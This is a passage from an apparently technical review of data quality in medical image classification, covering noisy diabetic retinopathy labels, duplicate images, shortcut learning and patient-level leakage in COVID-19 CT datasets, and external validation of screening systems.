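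Some of the new labels may also be wrong. Discussion among the Google specialists raised grades more often than it lowered them, whereas regrading the Kaggle images mostly lowered them. One possible reason is that Ju and colleagues used a majority vote, which can miss faint disease. Before the Google specialists discussed their grades, a majority of them had called 58 of the 125 mild eyes healthy. Ju and colleagues also show a photograph that Kaggle labelled proliferative. One doctor agreed but also listed two other conditions, a second recorded only other conditions, and the final label was "others".

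Even so, the new labels made better training data. On a separate set of 1,152 images with gold-standard labels, a network trained on the original grades reached an F1 score of 45.4%, and one trained on the majority vote reached 51.1%. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the regraded images for this reason. It also uses DRTiD, a set of 3,100 retinal photographs graded by both community health workers and an expert panel, so researchers can directly measure how poor labels affect a network.

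Sources disagree about how APTOS 2019 was graded. The competition text and a Hugging Face card both describe one clinician grading each image. *A survey on attention mechanisms for medical applications* (2022) describes two ophthalmologists grading independently under the English scheme, with a third to settle disagreements. It adds that Kaggle used a curated version of the data, so the two accounts may describe different releases. For the Kaggle files, one grader per image is the safer assumption. *A Benchmark for Studying Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) reports noise in APTOS images and labels but doesn't estimate how much. It also notes that the older Messidor collection of 1,200 photographs uses only four grades, from 0 to 3, so its labels don't match those of the five-grade collections.

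The reliability of a single grade depends on who gave it. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* found wide disagreement among graders at a hospital in Singapore, particularly among non-ophthalmologists. None of the graders had received standardised training for the task.

Duplicate photographs are easier to find than wrong grades, because a computer can compare files. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) examined a collection of 5,318 photographs covering several eye diseases. It found that 942 of them (17.7%) belonged to groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis. In 167 groups, the same photograph was labelled both glaucoma and healthy, so no network could be right about both copies. The DR class lost only 59 of its 1,509 images because of conflicting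 labels.

That rate can't be used to estimate duplication in Kaggle or APTOS, so researchers need to count duplicates in the copy they use. Comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, finds exact copies within minutes. It misses copies that someone has resized or compressed again, so a second pass should compare small greyscale versions of the images. The 2026 study removed every group of duplicates with conflicting labels and kept one image from each group whose labels agreed.

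### What a COVID-19 label records

A DR grade describes what a grader saw in a photograph, while a COVID-19 label may describe a patient, a scan or a slice. Labels at these three levels often differ.

RT-PCR tests whether a patient is infected, so an image labelled positive from the result may show normal lungs. Banerjee, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, tested two published networks on chest X-rays from Emory hospitals in the United States. They labelled an X-ray positive if the patient had a positive PCR result within three days of it. One network, CoroNet, missed 94% of these positive images. Some infected patients have normal X-rays, so an unknown share of the missed images showed no sign of disease. CT has the same problem early in the illness, when about half of patients have clear scans.

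The problem gets worse when researchers give every slice its patient's PCR label. Slices above and below the diseased areas can look normal but still be labeled positive. A network that calls them positive must be using something other than visible disease, such as the look of a particular scanner or a resemblance to other slices from the same patient. If an attack makes the network call such a slice negative, researchers count the attack as a success, even though that label fairly describes the image.

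Radiologists can avoid this by labelling what they see on each slice. Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023) did this for the ISFCT dataset from Isfahan, Iran, in *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*. They recorded eight features on every slice, including ground-glass opacity and consolidation, and labelled a slice COVID-19 if either lung had ground-glass opacity. These labels match the images better, but the comparison group was healthy, so a network could score perfectly by detecting ground-glass opacity from any cause. ISFCT therefore cannot be used to test networks on the harder task that Elmokadem and colleagues set their radiologists.

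### When the two classes come from different places

A network may learn to recognise where an image comes from instead of the disease. In COVIDx CT, for example, it could recognise the country. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative images, with 90% of the positives from hospital A and 90% of the negatives from hospital B. A network that recognises only the hospital will be right 90% of the time. An internal test can't expose this shortcut, because the test images follow the same pattern.

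Much of the best-known evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on X-rays and found that they relied on features such as left and right markers and the edges of the image. The networks looked accurate in internal tests but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues did not test CT, although some papers cite their study as if they had.

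Banerjee and colleagues detected false alarms by running the networks on X-rays taken before the virus existed, so every positive result had to be wrong. One network, COVID-Net, gave a positive result for 55% of the images in one American collection, 23% in another and 0.5% in a third. Researchers can do the same with CT scans from before December 2019.

Banerjee and colleagues' explanation for these errors is less secure. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, suggested that breathing tubes and other support devices influenced COVID-Net. Such devices are common in intensive care, so they could easily have become a shortcut. But in the collection where COVID-Net flagged 55.3% of all images, the paper's table appears to show that it flagged 52.7% of those with support devices. If that reading is right, the devices did not make a false alarm more likely.

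In *Common pitfalls and recommendations* (final version 2021), Roberts and colleagues reviewed COVID-19 papers on both X-rays and CT. They screened 2,212 studies, examined 62 in detail and judged that none of the models had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Some X-ray studies took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a network could do well on those data by distinguishing children from adults.

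Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models*, offer a quick check for CT. For each collection they averaged all the positive images into one picture and all the negative images into another, giving every image equal weight. They then counted how many pixels each average had at every grey level and compared the two histograms with a chi-squared distance, which is larger when the histograms differ more. They applied the method to five collections:

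| Collection | Distance between classes | What the averages showed |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx CT-2A | 14.9 | Clear differences in the histograms, and arcs in the lower part of the image that no other collection had |
| COVID-CT | 7.9 | Black corners in the negatives, light grey corners in the positives |
| Soares, 2,482 images | 7.4 | Similar brightness and contrast, slightly wider range of greys in the negatives |
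| MID-CT, one Iranian hospital | 1.5 | Almost identical histograms |
| MosMedData, Moscow | 0.1 | Almost identical histograms |

The corners of a CT slice contain no lung, so they are an especially clear warning sign in the COVID-CT images. A network could use them to distinguish figures in COVID-19 papers from the negative images, most of which came from other sources.

MID-CT is a private collection that Horry and colleagues assembled to show what a well-controlled dataset looks like. They took only the middle CT slice from each of 1,245 patients, all scanned on the same machine, and processed the slices identically. MosMedData comes from several Moscow clinics but went through one central process, which suggests that consistent processing may matter more than the number of clinics.

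The distances are harder to interpret than the pictures. Horry and colleagues describe the Soares images as consistent across classes, but their distance of 7.4 is nearly as large as COVID-CT's 7.9 and five times MID-CT's. Their favourable verdict therefore rests on the look of the averages more than on the number. The scale is also particular to their calculation. A common form of the chi-squared distance is

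$$\chi^2 = \sum_b \frac{(p_b - q_b)^2}{p_b + q_b},$$

where $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the shares of pixels at grey level $b$ in the two averages. This version can never exceed 2, so Horry and colleagues must have used a different formula or scaling. Their figures can rank the five collections against one another, but a researcher can't compare a distance calculated another way with them.

It is better to compare the distance with what chance alone would produce in the same collection. To estimate this, the researcher shuffles the positive and negative labels among patients and recalculates the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the classes differ by more than chance. But COVID-19 itself brightens the lungs in the scans, so even a clean collection may show some difference. Repeating the comparison with the lungs blacked out removes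 most signs of the disease and leaves the corners, scanner table and other background.

Averaging can also miss shortcuts. A small text label that appears in a different place on each image fades from the average, and compression marks may cancel out. Horry and colleagues list other differences to check, including image size, resolution, compression and the part of the chest that each slice shows. Some slices in COVIDx CT-2A show mostly heart and little lung. If one class has more of these slices, a network can learn anatomy instead of disease. A researcher can test for the simplest shortcuts by trying to predict the class from the image's width, height and file size alone.

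Horry and colleagues predicted from their averages that networks trained on COVID-CT and COVIDx CT-2A would transfer poorly to other collections. Their later tests only partly confirmed this.

Retinal collections need the same check. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* found 17 original image sizes in APTOS, from 474 to 4,288 pixels wide. If most of the severe cases came from one clinic with one kind of camera, a model could partly infer the grade from image size. A table of grades by image size would show this, but only for a copy of the dataset that keeps the original sizes.

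### The same patient in training and test

Horry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on each of four collections and tested it on held-out images from that collection. Without special image processing, the network scored 97.5% on the Soares dataset and 80% on MID-CT. MID-CT has one image per patient, so no patient could appear in both the training and test sets. The Soares dataset has about 21 images per patient, so its higher score may partly reflect leakage.

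Researchers can assign CT slices to training or test at random (a slice-wise split) or keep all of each patient's slices in the same set (a patient-wise split). A slice-wise split causes leakage because neighbouring slices are almost identical, and even distant slices share the patient's build and the scanner's settings. When Parsarad and colleagues plotted slices from ten randomly chosen ISFCT patients so that similar images lay close together, the slices formed ten separate clusters.

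The ISFCT dataset has 83,166 slices from 178 people with COVID-19 and 156 healthy people, or about 250 slices per person. Parsarad and colleagues trained nine networks on it under each kind of split:

| Network | Slice-wise accuracy | Patient-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 99% | 60% |
| M1-COVID | 99% | 58% |
| M2-COVID | 99% | 61% |
| NASNet-based COVID network | 94% | 66% |
| VGG16 | 84% | 62% |
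| ResNet50V2 | 84% | 59% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 52% | 44% |
| MobileNet | 52% | 49% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 50% | 48% |

The three most accurate networks lost around 40 points when they had to classify new patients. Parsarad and colleagues retrained COVID-Net, the X-ray network that Banerjee and colleagues tested, on CT slices. They also designed two small networks, M1-COVID and M2-COVID, which did as well as COVID-Net under the slice-wise split. That split made the task so easy that the results could not be used to tell a good design from a basic one.

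Some of these numbers can't be right, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. For ResNet50V2 under the slice-wise split, the paper gives 46% sensitivity and 76% specificity but 84% accuracy. The patient-wise figures for M1-COVID have a similar error. Three of the nine networks also performed at about chance level under both splits, so their results can't be used to judge the effect of leakage. But the results for COVID-Net, M2-COVID and the NASNet-based network are consistent, and all three networks performed much worse under the patient-wise split.

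Leakage may not explain the whole gap. A patient-wise accuracy of about 60% is poor for separating slices with ground-glass opacities from those without, and a better-trained network might have scored higher and shown a smaller drop.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of leakage more cleanly in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. They took MRI scans of 200 people and randomly labelled each person as having Alzheimer's disease or not. Because the labels were unrelated to the images, accuracy on new people should be about 50%. Three networks scored 49 to 53% with a patient-wise split. Their scores rose to 94 to 96% with a slice-wise split, because they had learned to recognise the people and recall each person's made-up label.

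Yagis and colleagues also found that leakage inflated accuracy more in small datasets. With the real Alzheimer's labels, it added 28 to 31 percentage points for 200 people and 41 to 45 for groups of 34. Smaller datasets made it harder to classify unseen people, but recognising a person from other slices remained easy. The Soares dataset, with 120 patients, falls between these sizes. The figures are from brain MRI and may differ for chest CT, but the same mechanism applies wherever one patient contributes many similar slices.

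A network that recognises patients is also a poor subject for an adversarial test. If a small change to the image ruins its accuracy, the change may only have stopped it from recognising the patient. We would learn little from this about how easily someone could fool a network that had learned to find disease.

The same patients can also appear in more than one collection. COVIDx CT-2A contains positive scans from MosMedData and negative images from COVID-CT. A researcher who trains a network on COVIDx CT-2A and tests it on MosMedData may think the test is external, even though the network was trained on some of the same scans. Horry and colleagues removed the shared images before they compared collections. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name, and warn that their users may unknowingly test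 on training images.

Leakage can also arise while researchers prepare their images. They often enlarge a training set with rotated or flipped copies. If they make the copies before dividing the data, versions of one image can end up in both the training and test sets. The safe order is to remove duplicates, divide the data by patient, and then copy only the training images.

### A worked example with 120 patients

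A random 80/20 split of the Soares dataset's 2,482 slices puts 1,986 in training and 496 in the test set. The slices come from 120 patients, an average of about 21 each, so most patients are likely to have slices in both sets.

Take a patient with $m$ slices, one of which is in the test set. The network has seen no other slice from this patient only if the remaining $m-1$ slices are all in the test set too. Each lands there with a probability of about 0.2, so

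$$P(\text{no other slice in training}) \approx 0.2^{\,m-1}.$$

If a typical patient with 21 slices has one in the test set, an average of 16 of the other 20 are in training, and the chance that none are is $0.2^{20}$, or about 1 in 100 trillion. Patients probably don't all have the same number of slices, but even for one with only five, the chance is 0.16%. The test set will contain slices from about 119 of the 120 patients, and almost certainly all of those patients will also be in the training set. The test therefore measures how well a network classifies new slices from patients it was trained on, whereas a hospital would need it to classify new patients.

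Splitting the data by patient solves this problem but shows how little data there is. A fifth of 120 patients is 24, with about 496 slices in total. Suppose a network classifies 475 of those slices correctly, or 95.8%. If each slice were independent evidence, the 95% confidence interval would run from 93.6% to 97.2% (by Wilson's method, which works for proportions near 100%). But if the network is either right about all of a patient's slices or wrong about all of them, the evidence consists of only 24 results, and 23 correct out of 24 is also 95.8%.

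| What counts as one result | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice | 475 of 496 | 95.8% | 93.6 to 97.2% |
| Patient | 23 of 24 | 95.8% | 79.8 to 99.3% |

The second interval is more than five times as wide. The truth usually lies somewhere between, depending on how strongly errors cluster within patients. If $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two slices from the same patient, the effective number of independent results is roughly

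$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $n = 496$ slices, about 21 slices per patient and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective number of slices is about 46. Even with a weak correlation of 0.2, it is only about 100.

This uncertainty matters when researchers compare two networks. If errors affect whole patients, one extra mistake among 24 patients lowers accuracy by about 4 points, so a defence with an apparent 4-point gain may have helped with only one patient. Five-fold cross-validation makes better use of the data by testing every patient once. The researcher divides the patients into five groups and trains five networks, each tested on the group left out of its training. If the networks were right about 115 of the 120 patients, the confidence interval for accuracy would be about 90.6 to 98.2%.

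The standard files of the Soares dataset don't identify patients, so they don't allow any of this. Grouping similar images by computer would help keep neighbouring slices together, but slices from the top and bottom of the same chest can look very different. A study that needs results for new patients should use a collection that allows a patient-wise split, such as COVIDx CT or MosMedData.

### Two eyes from one patient

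Retinal photographs have a milder version of the same problem. The full Kaggle/EyePACS collection has 88,702 photographs from 44,351 patients, one of each eye. Splitting the photographs at random 80/20 puts a photograph of the patient's other eye in the training set for about 80% of the test photographs.

Photographs of a patient's two eyes differ more than neighbouring CT slices do. They show different vessels and lesions, so memorising one helps less with the other. But they probably share a camera and often have a similar grade, so it is still worth using the Kaggle file names to keep them in the same split. With two images per patient, the formula above at most halves the effective number of results, which would make the confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide.

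Researchers using APTOS can't keep images of a patient's two eyes in the same subset, as *RDE-DR* acknowledges. Some researchers download a version already divided into training, validation and test images. *Comparative Analysis of CNN and Transformer Models for Multi-Class Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* used such a version to make its results reproducible, although the source of the download doesn't explain how the images were divided. Papers that use the same split are easier to compare, but they may all have the same leakage.

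*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework* also used a ready-made split, with 2,930 training, 366 validation and 366 test images. Its researchers treated it as a split by image and searched for near-duplicates across the three parts. That search can find repeated photographs of one eye but will usually miss a patient's other eye. They used Messidor-2 only for external testing. *ORDER-DR* also trained on APTOS and tested on Messidor-2. It reported results per image and made no claim about accuracy per patient. Because the APTOS photographs come from India and the Messidor-2 photographs from France, the same person is very unlikely to be in both.

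## Testing on other hospitals and other cameras

When the data are split by patient, the test images still come from the same hospitals as the training images, so the test doesn't expose shortcuts. An external test uses images from somewhere else. In these tests, networks that detect COVID-19 on CT have often done no better than guessing. DR networks have generally lost less accuracy, although their results depend heavily on what counts as disease and how unreadable photographs are handled.

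### How to run an external test

At the end of development, the researcher freezes the network's weights, the image preparation and the decision threshold. If someone adjusts the threshold after seeing results on the outside images and then tests on them again, those images have become development data. The same is true if someone tries six versions of the network on them and reports only the best.

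The labels must also mean the same thing in both places. For DR, the researcher has to check whether "referable" starts at mild or moderate disease, and whether it includes macular oedema. For COVID-19, the comparison patients should have similar conditions in both places. The researcher should decide in advance how to count unreadable images.

Studies should report sensitivity, specificity and the number of patients for each site, because a pooled figure can hide a network's failure at a small hospital. Each site also needs enough patients with the disease to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a network detects 45 of 50 cases, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is 79% to 96%.

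A frozen threshold can fail even when the network still ranks patients well. Suppose the scores of healthy people follow a bell curve centred on $\mu_0$ and those of diseased people a bell curve centred on $\mu_1$, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold $t$,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(\mu_1 - t), \quad \text{specificity} = \Phi(t - \mu_0), \quad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

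where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Let the curves start at 0 and 2.5, with the threshold halfway between them at 1.25. Two different things could then go wrong at a new hospital:

| At the new hospital | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 89% | 89% | 0.96 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 96% | 77% | 0.96 |
| Healthy scores rise by 0.5, diseased scores fall by 0.5 | 77% | 77% | 0.86 |

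If all scores rise, moving the threshold to 1.75 fully restores the original performance, but if the two groups' scores move closer together, no threshold can. When sensitivity and specificity both fall, the network has become worse at telling the groups apart. A hospital that wants to reset the threshold should choose it on one set of its own patients, measure the result on another, and also report the performance at the original threshold.

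A single external collection may be unusually easy or hard. Researchers with several collections can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each collection. GDRBench, which Haoxuan Che and colleagues released in 2023, applies this design to public DR collections. It also has a harder version, in which a network is trained on one collection and tested on the others. Testing on several collections gives a better estimate of how much performance varies between places, but the scores still combine the effects of different photographs and different graders.

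### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy depends on the mix of patients, so a network that gives almost everyone the same answer can still have high accuracy. One of the CT networks that Horry and colleagues tested on an outside collection labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. It had a sensitivity of 98.3%, a specificity of 1.7% and an accuracy of 50.0%. These percentages fit a test set of 240 images in which the network correctly classified 118 of 120 positives and 2 of 120 negatives. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would be 88.6% in a collection where 90% of the images were positive.

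Two networks can also have the same accuracy and fail in opposite ways. The clearest example comes from chest X-rays, not CT. These are the counts that Banerjee and colleagues report for COVID-Net and CoroNet on the Emory X-rays:

| X-ray network | Called positive, infected patients | Called positive, other patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 1,255 of 2,044 (61%) | 1,296 of 2,132 (61%) | 50% |
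| CoroNet | 129 of 2,044 (6%) | 193 of 2,132 (9%) | 50% |

COVID-Net flagged the same share of infected and uninfected patients, so a positive result did not help doctors judge whether a patient was infected. CoroNet was slightly more likely to flag uninfected patients than infected ones. Hospitals relying on COVID-Net would have filled isolation wards with uninfected people, while those relying on CoroNet would have sent most infected people home.

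Balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, does not depend on the mix of patients. A network that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is a useful summary, but it would not distinguish COVID-Net from CoroNet either, so sensitivity and specificity still need to appear beside it.

### CT networks on other collections

Silva, Luz and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning*, report that accuracy dropped from 87.68% to 56.16% in their cross-dataset test. The two figures come from different networks, one trained on COVID-CT's training images and the other on the Soares dataset, so the 31-point drop does not measure how much accuracy one network lost at a new hospital. Both networks were tested on the same 203 COVID-CT images, of which the first classified 178 correctly and the second 114.

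The Soares-trained network correctly classified 52 of the 98 positive images and 62 of the 105 negative ones, which is close to chance on both. In the opposite direction, a network trained on COVID-CT had an accuracy of 45.25% on the 2,482 Soares images. Its sensitivity was 54%, and its specificity works out to 36%.

Horry and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks separately on COVID-CT, COVIDx CT-2A, the Soares dataset and MID-CT, then tested each network on the other three collections. They had removed scans showing other pneumonias from COVIDx CT-2A so that every network had the same two classes.

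The tables in their paper seem to have the training and test collections the wrong way round. For example, one table is supposed to show a network trained on COVID-CT and tested on three other collections. But the percentages in all its rows fit 98 positive and 105 negative images, which is COVID-CT's own test set. The other tables show the same pattern. With the labels corrected, these are the accuracies of the networks without any special image processing:

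| Trained on | Tested on COVID-CT | Tested on COVIDx CT-2A | Tested on Soares | Tested on MID-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT | 69.0% | 38.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| COVIDx CT-2A | 51.2% | 98.9% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Soares | 52.7% | 75.7% | 97.5% | 53.0% |
| MID-CT | 50.2% | unclear | 61.3% | 80.0% |

(The paper prints identical figures for two combinations of COVIDx CT-2A and MID-CT, and they fit only the test on MID-CT.)

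The network trained on COVID-CT performed at chance level on all three outside collections. On COVIDx CT-2A, it had a sensitivity of 83.1% and a specificity of 16.9%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Its raw accuracy was lower, at 38.7%, because it labelled most images positive when only about a third were.

Networks transferred far better between the Soares dataset and COVIDx CT-2A. Horry and colleagues also tried two ways of adjusting contrast and a first layer of Gabor filters, which pick out edges and textures of a particular width and direction. This gave six versions of each network. The best scores between the two collections were 84.4% on COVIDx CT-2A and 85.8% on Soares. Both are encouraging, but each is the best of six, and other versions scored as low as 60.9% on COVIDx CT-2A. On Soares, all six scored between 81.3% and 85.8%.

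Horry and colleagues conclude that a network trained on a small, consistent collection (Soares) generalised better than one trained on a large, mixed collection. If the labels are reversed, the 85.8% result came from the network trained on the large collection. Either way, the two best results differ by only 1.4 points and each version was trained only once, so the experiment can't show which collection leads to better generalisation.

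A network trained on tidy data can still do poorly on other collections. The one trained on MID-CT reached only 61.3% on Soares. Horry and colleagues attribute this to MID-CT having a single slice per patient, while the other collections contain slices from many heights.

Horry and colleagues also ran their networks on MosMedData, where a good network should give higher scores to scans with more of the lung affected. The average COVID-19 score from the best combination, two Soares-trained networks, rose from 25% for CT-0 to 32% for CT-1, 51% for CT-2, 66% for CT-3 and 96% for CT-4. This trend is evidence that the networks had learned something about diseased lungs. But 684 of the 856 scans with a positive label are CT-1, and their average score would count as negative at a threshold of 50%. They also chose the combination after looking at how its parts performed on MosMedData, so the result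 is not a fully independent test.

Single slices from public collections are a poor substitute for a hospital scan, so tests on whole volumes are especially useful. Dan Nguyen and colleagues trained nine networks on different combinations of scans from Texas, China, Iran and Moscow for *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images*. They kept each patient in one set. The network trained on the Texan and Iranian scans did well on new patients from both places but failed on the Chinese scans:

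| Test scans | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 91% | 0.937 |
| Iran | 94% | 0.926 |
| China | 57% | 0.475 |

The Chinese test set had 312 positive and 540 negative scans, so a network that always answered "negative" would have scored 63%. Changing the threshold could not have made this network useful, because an AUC of 0.475 means that it ranked infected patients slightly below the others. Nguyen and colleagues had already chosen a separate threshold for each collection, which gave the networks an advantage they would not have had in a test with thresholds fixed in advance. Across all nine networks, the AUC on unseen collections ranged from 0.380 to 0.570.

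Adding a second source of training scans helped only where that source was relevant to the test. Adding the Iranian scans raised the AUC on Texan patients from 0.826 to 0.937, but a network trained on both was still useless on scans from China. Adding the Moscow scans, which had only positive labels in this study, made performance worse on the other three collections. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to recognise Moscow scans and classify them as positive.

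The comparison patients also differed between countries. The COVID-negative patients in Iran all had normal lungs, half of those in Texas had signs of another infection, and well over half of the negative scans from China showed common pneumonia. Some files contained Hounsfield units and others relative grey levels. The failure in China therefore occurred with a new population, a harder diagnosis and different files all at once.

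*Assisting scalable diagnosis automatically via CT images in the combat against COVID-19* describes a network trained on 920 patients with COVID-19 and 1,073 with other pneumonias. On an independent set of 522 patients, it reached 94.3% accuracy. By 23 March 2020, six hospitals had used it 11,966 times, with a sensitivity of 91.12% and a specificity of 88.50% against PCR. This result deserves more weight than most because the developers trained the network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias, which is difficult, and measured its performance in hospitals. But it dates from the first wave, when other viral pneumonias were unusually rare, so the specificity might not hold in an ordinary influenza season.

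### Repeating Google's DR study with public photographs

Google's 2016 network had an AUC of 0.99 on both its EyePACS test set and the French Messidor-2 set. In *Replication study*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018) tried to reproduce this result with public data. Like Google, they used the Inception-v3 design and averaged the scores of ten networks. But they had to train on the Kaggle/EyePACS photographs, which had only one grade each, and guess some settings that Google had not published.

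These are the results at the operating point that favoured sensitivity:

| Test photographs | Google: AUC | Google: sensitivity / specificity | Voets: AUC | Voets: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 0.99 | 97.5% / 93.4% | 0.94 | 89.9% / 83.8% |
| Messidor-2 | 0.99 | 96.1% / 93.9% | 0.80 | 73.7% / 69.7% |

(A journal version followed in 2019, so later papers may quote slightly different figures.)

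Sensitivity and specificity both fell by about 15 points between EyePACS and Messidor-2, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the drop. Differences in the French patients and cameras can't be the whole explanation either, since Google's network performed well on the same 1,748 photographs.

Labels may account for part of the difference. Google had ophthalmologists regrade all its images, including Messidor-2, and counted macular oedema as referable. Voets and colleagues used the existing Messidor-2 grades and trained their model to detect only moderate or worse DR. The two studies therefore used different labels for the same photographs. Small technical choices also affected performance. When Voets and colleagues scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 on EyePACS and from 0.80 to 0.75 on Messidor-2.

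Leaving unreadable photographs out of training did not help. Voets and colleagues also say that Google's study or their own may have contained a mistake. They don't think their result invalidates Google's main finding, and later studies of screening support that view. The replication does show that researchers who train a substitute on Kaggle images, as in most studies of attacks on DR networks, may be attacking a much weaker network than Google's.

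### Seven screening systems in two American cities

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) is the best independent comparison of finished products. The researchers invited 23 companies to submit DR screening systems, and five companies supplied seven systems. Each company delivered locked software on a computer without an internet connection. The researchers then ran the systems on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 American veterans who had attended screening in Seattle or Atlanta. None of the photographs had been used to train the systems.

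Sensitivity ranged from 50.98 to 85.90% and specificity from 60.42 to 83.69%. The lowest sensitivity is often alarming to readers, who may think that one system missed half of all serious disease. But the veterans' clinics refer a patient with any DR at all, and a system was also supposed to refer anyone whose photographs were unreadable. The study's counts of visits show what this did to the positive class:

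| Reason for referral | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable photographs | 3,537 (54%) | 324 (17%) |
| Mild DR | 2,364 (36%) | 957 (49%) |
| Moderate DR or worse | 626 (10%) | 657 (34%) |
| All referable visits | 6,527 of 21,797 | 1,938 of 13,104 |

In Seattle, only one referable visit in ten involved moderate or worse disease, so sensitivity there mainly measured whether the systems rejected bad photographs and noticed mild DR. Atlanta used the same camera model but had far fewer unreadable photographs, probably because its staff routinely used drops to widen the pupils and Seattle's did not. A difference in clinic routine was therefore enough to change what sensitivity measured.

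The difference in disease rates also makes some site results easy to misread. Of the patients a system referred, 42 to 63% in Seattle were referable, but only 25 to 39% in Atlanta. Referable visits were half as common in Atlanta, so false alarms made up a larger share of the positive results there, and the lower percentages don't mean that the systems did worse.

To check the original labels, Lee and colleagues had experts regrade 735 visits. Against the new grades, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82.22% and a specificity of 84.36%, and six of the seven systems were significantly worse than them on at least one of these measures. In readable photographs, the human graders caught every case of moderate or worse disease. Three systems were not significantly different from them in sensitivity, but three others were significantly less sensitive. One caught only 74.42% of the proliferative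 cases, which are the most urgent.

That last result is the most worrying, because neither mild disease nor unreadable photographs can explain it. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were in use in clinics. The companies took part on condition that Lee and colleagues kept the results anonymous, so a buyer can't tell which product missed those patients.

### DR screening in ordinary clinics

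Other studies have found better performance. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* reports a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% for referable DR over more than 100,000 consecutive visits. EyeArt's maker, Eyenuk, was one of the five companies in Lee's study, but that study anonymised the companies' results, so a direct comparison is impossible. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% among 900 people at ten primary-care sites, in the trial that supported its FDA authorisation.

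A network developed in Singapore by Daniel Ting and colleagues also transferred well. *Use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* reports a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 91.6% for DR, and says that the developers tested the network externally in 11 groups of patients. The Croatian paper counts ten such groups plus Singapore's national screening programme. That programme also supplied training images, so ten is the better count.

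A study of Google's system in Thailand found a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, as *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection: AI Models and Approaches* reports. Before that study, in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google had observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in Thai clinics. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the nurses worked in rooms they could not darken. Patients with rejected photographs then faced a trip to a specialist, even if their eyes were healthy. A sensitivity figure based only on accepted photographs does not count these rejections or the extra trips.

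*From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89% "among gradable images". Some of the variation between studies was associated with the type of camera and the country's income level.

Lee's figures for Seattle give an idea of how many referrals the restriction leaves out. In 1,000 visits there, about 701 patients had no DR and 162 had unreadable photographs. A system with 89% specificity would wrongly refer about 77 of the patients without DR. If the clinic also referred everyone with unreadable photographs, as Seattle did, that would add 162 referrals, about twice the number of false alarms.

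The term "real-world" also doesn't guarantee that a system was tested in the field. *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a systematic review, includes the 2016 Google study and Ting's study, but its table lists the setting of both as "dataset". It also includes studies from clinics and community programmes in India, Africa, China and elsewhere, which are closer to what a health service needs to know.

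Before running an external test of a retinal foundation model, researchers need to check whether the model has already learned from the test images. These large networks first learn from huge numbers of unlabelled retinal images, and researchers then train them on a smaller labelled set for a task such as grading DR. RETFound, which Yukun Zhou and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2023, first learned from a set that included the Kaggle/EyePACS photographs, without their grades. Training RETFound on APTOS and testing it on Kaggle/EyePACS is therefore not a fully external test, even though the labelled data are separate.

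### Ten networks and an unfamiliar camera

Results on images from other hospitals or cameras can also depend on chance events in training. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The training data do not determine which of these networks results.

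D'Amour and colleagues trained ten DR networks on photographs from EyePACS and Indian eye hospitals. The networks had the same design, data and ImageNet starting point, and differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the DR training. They tested each network on 3,712 photographs of the usual kind and 287 from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

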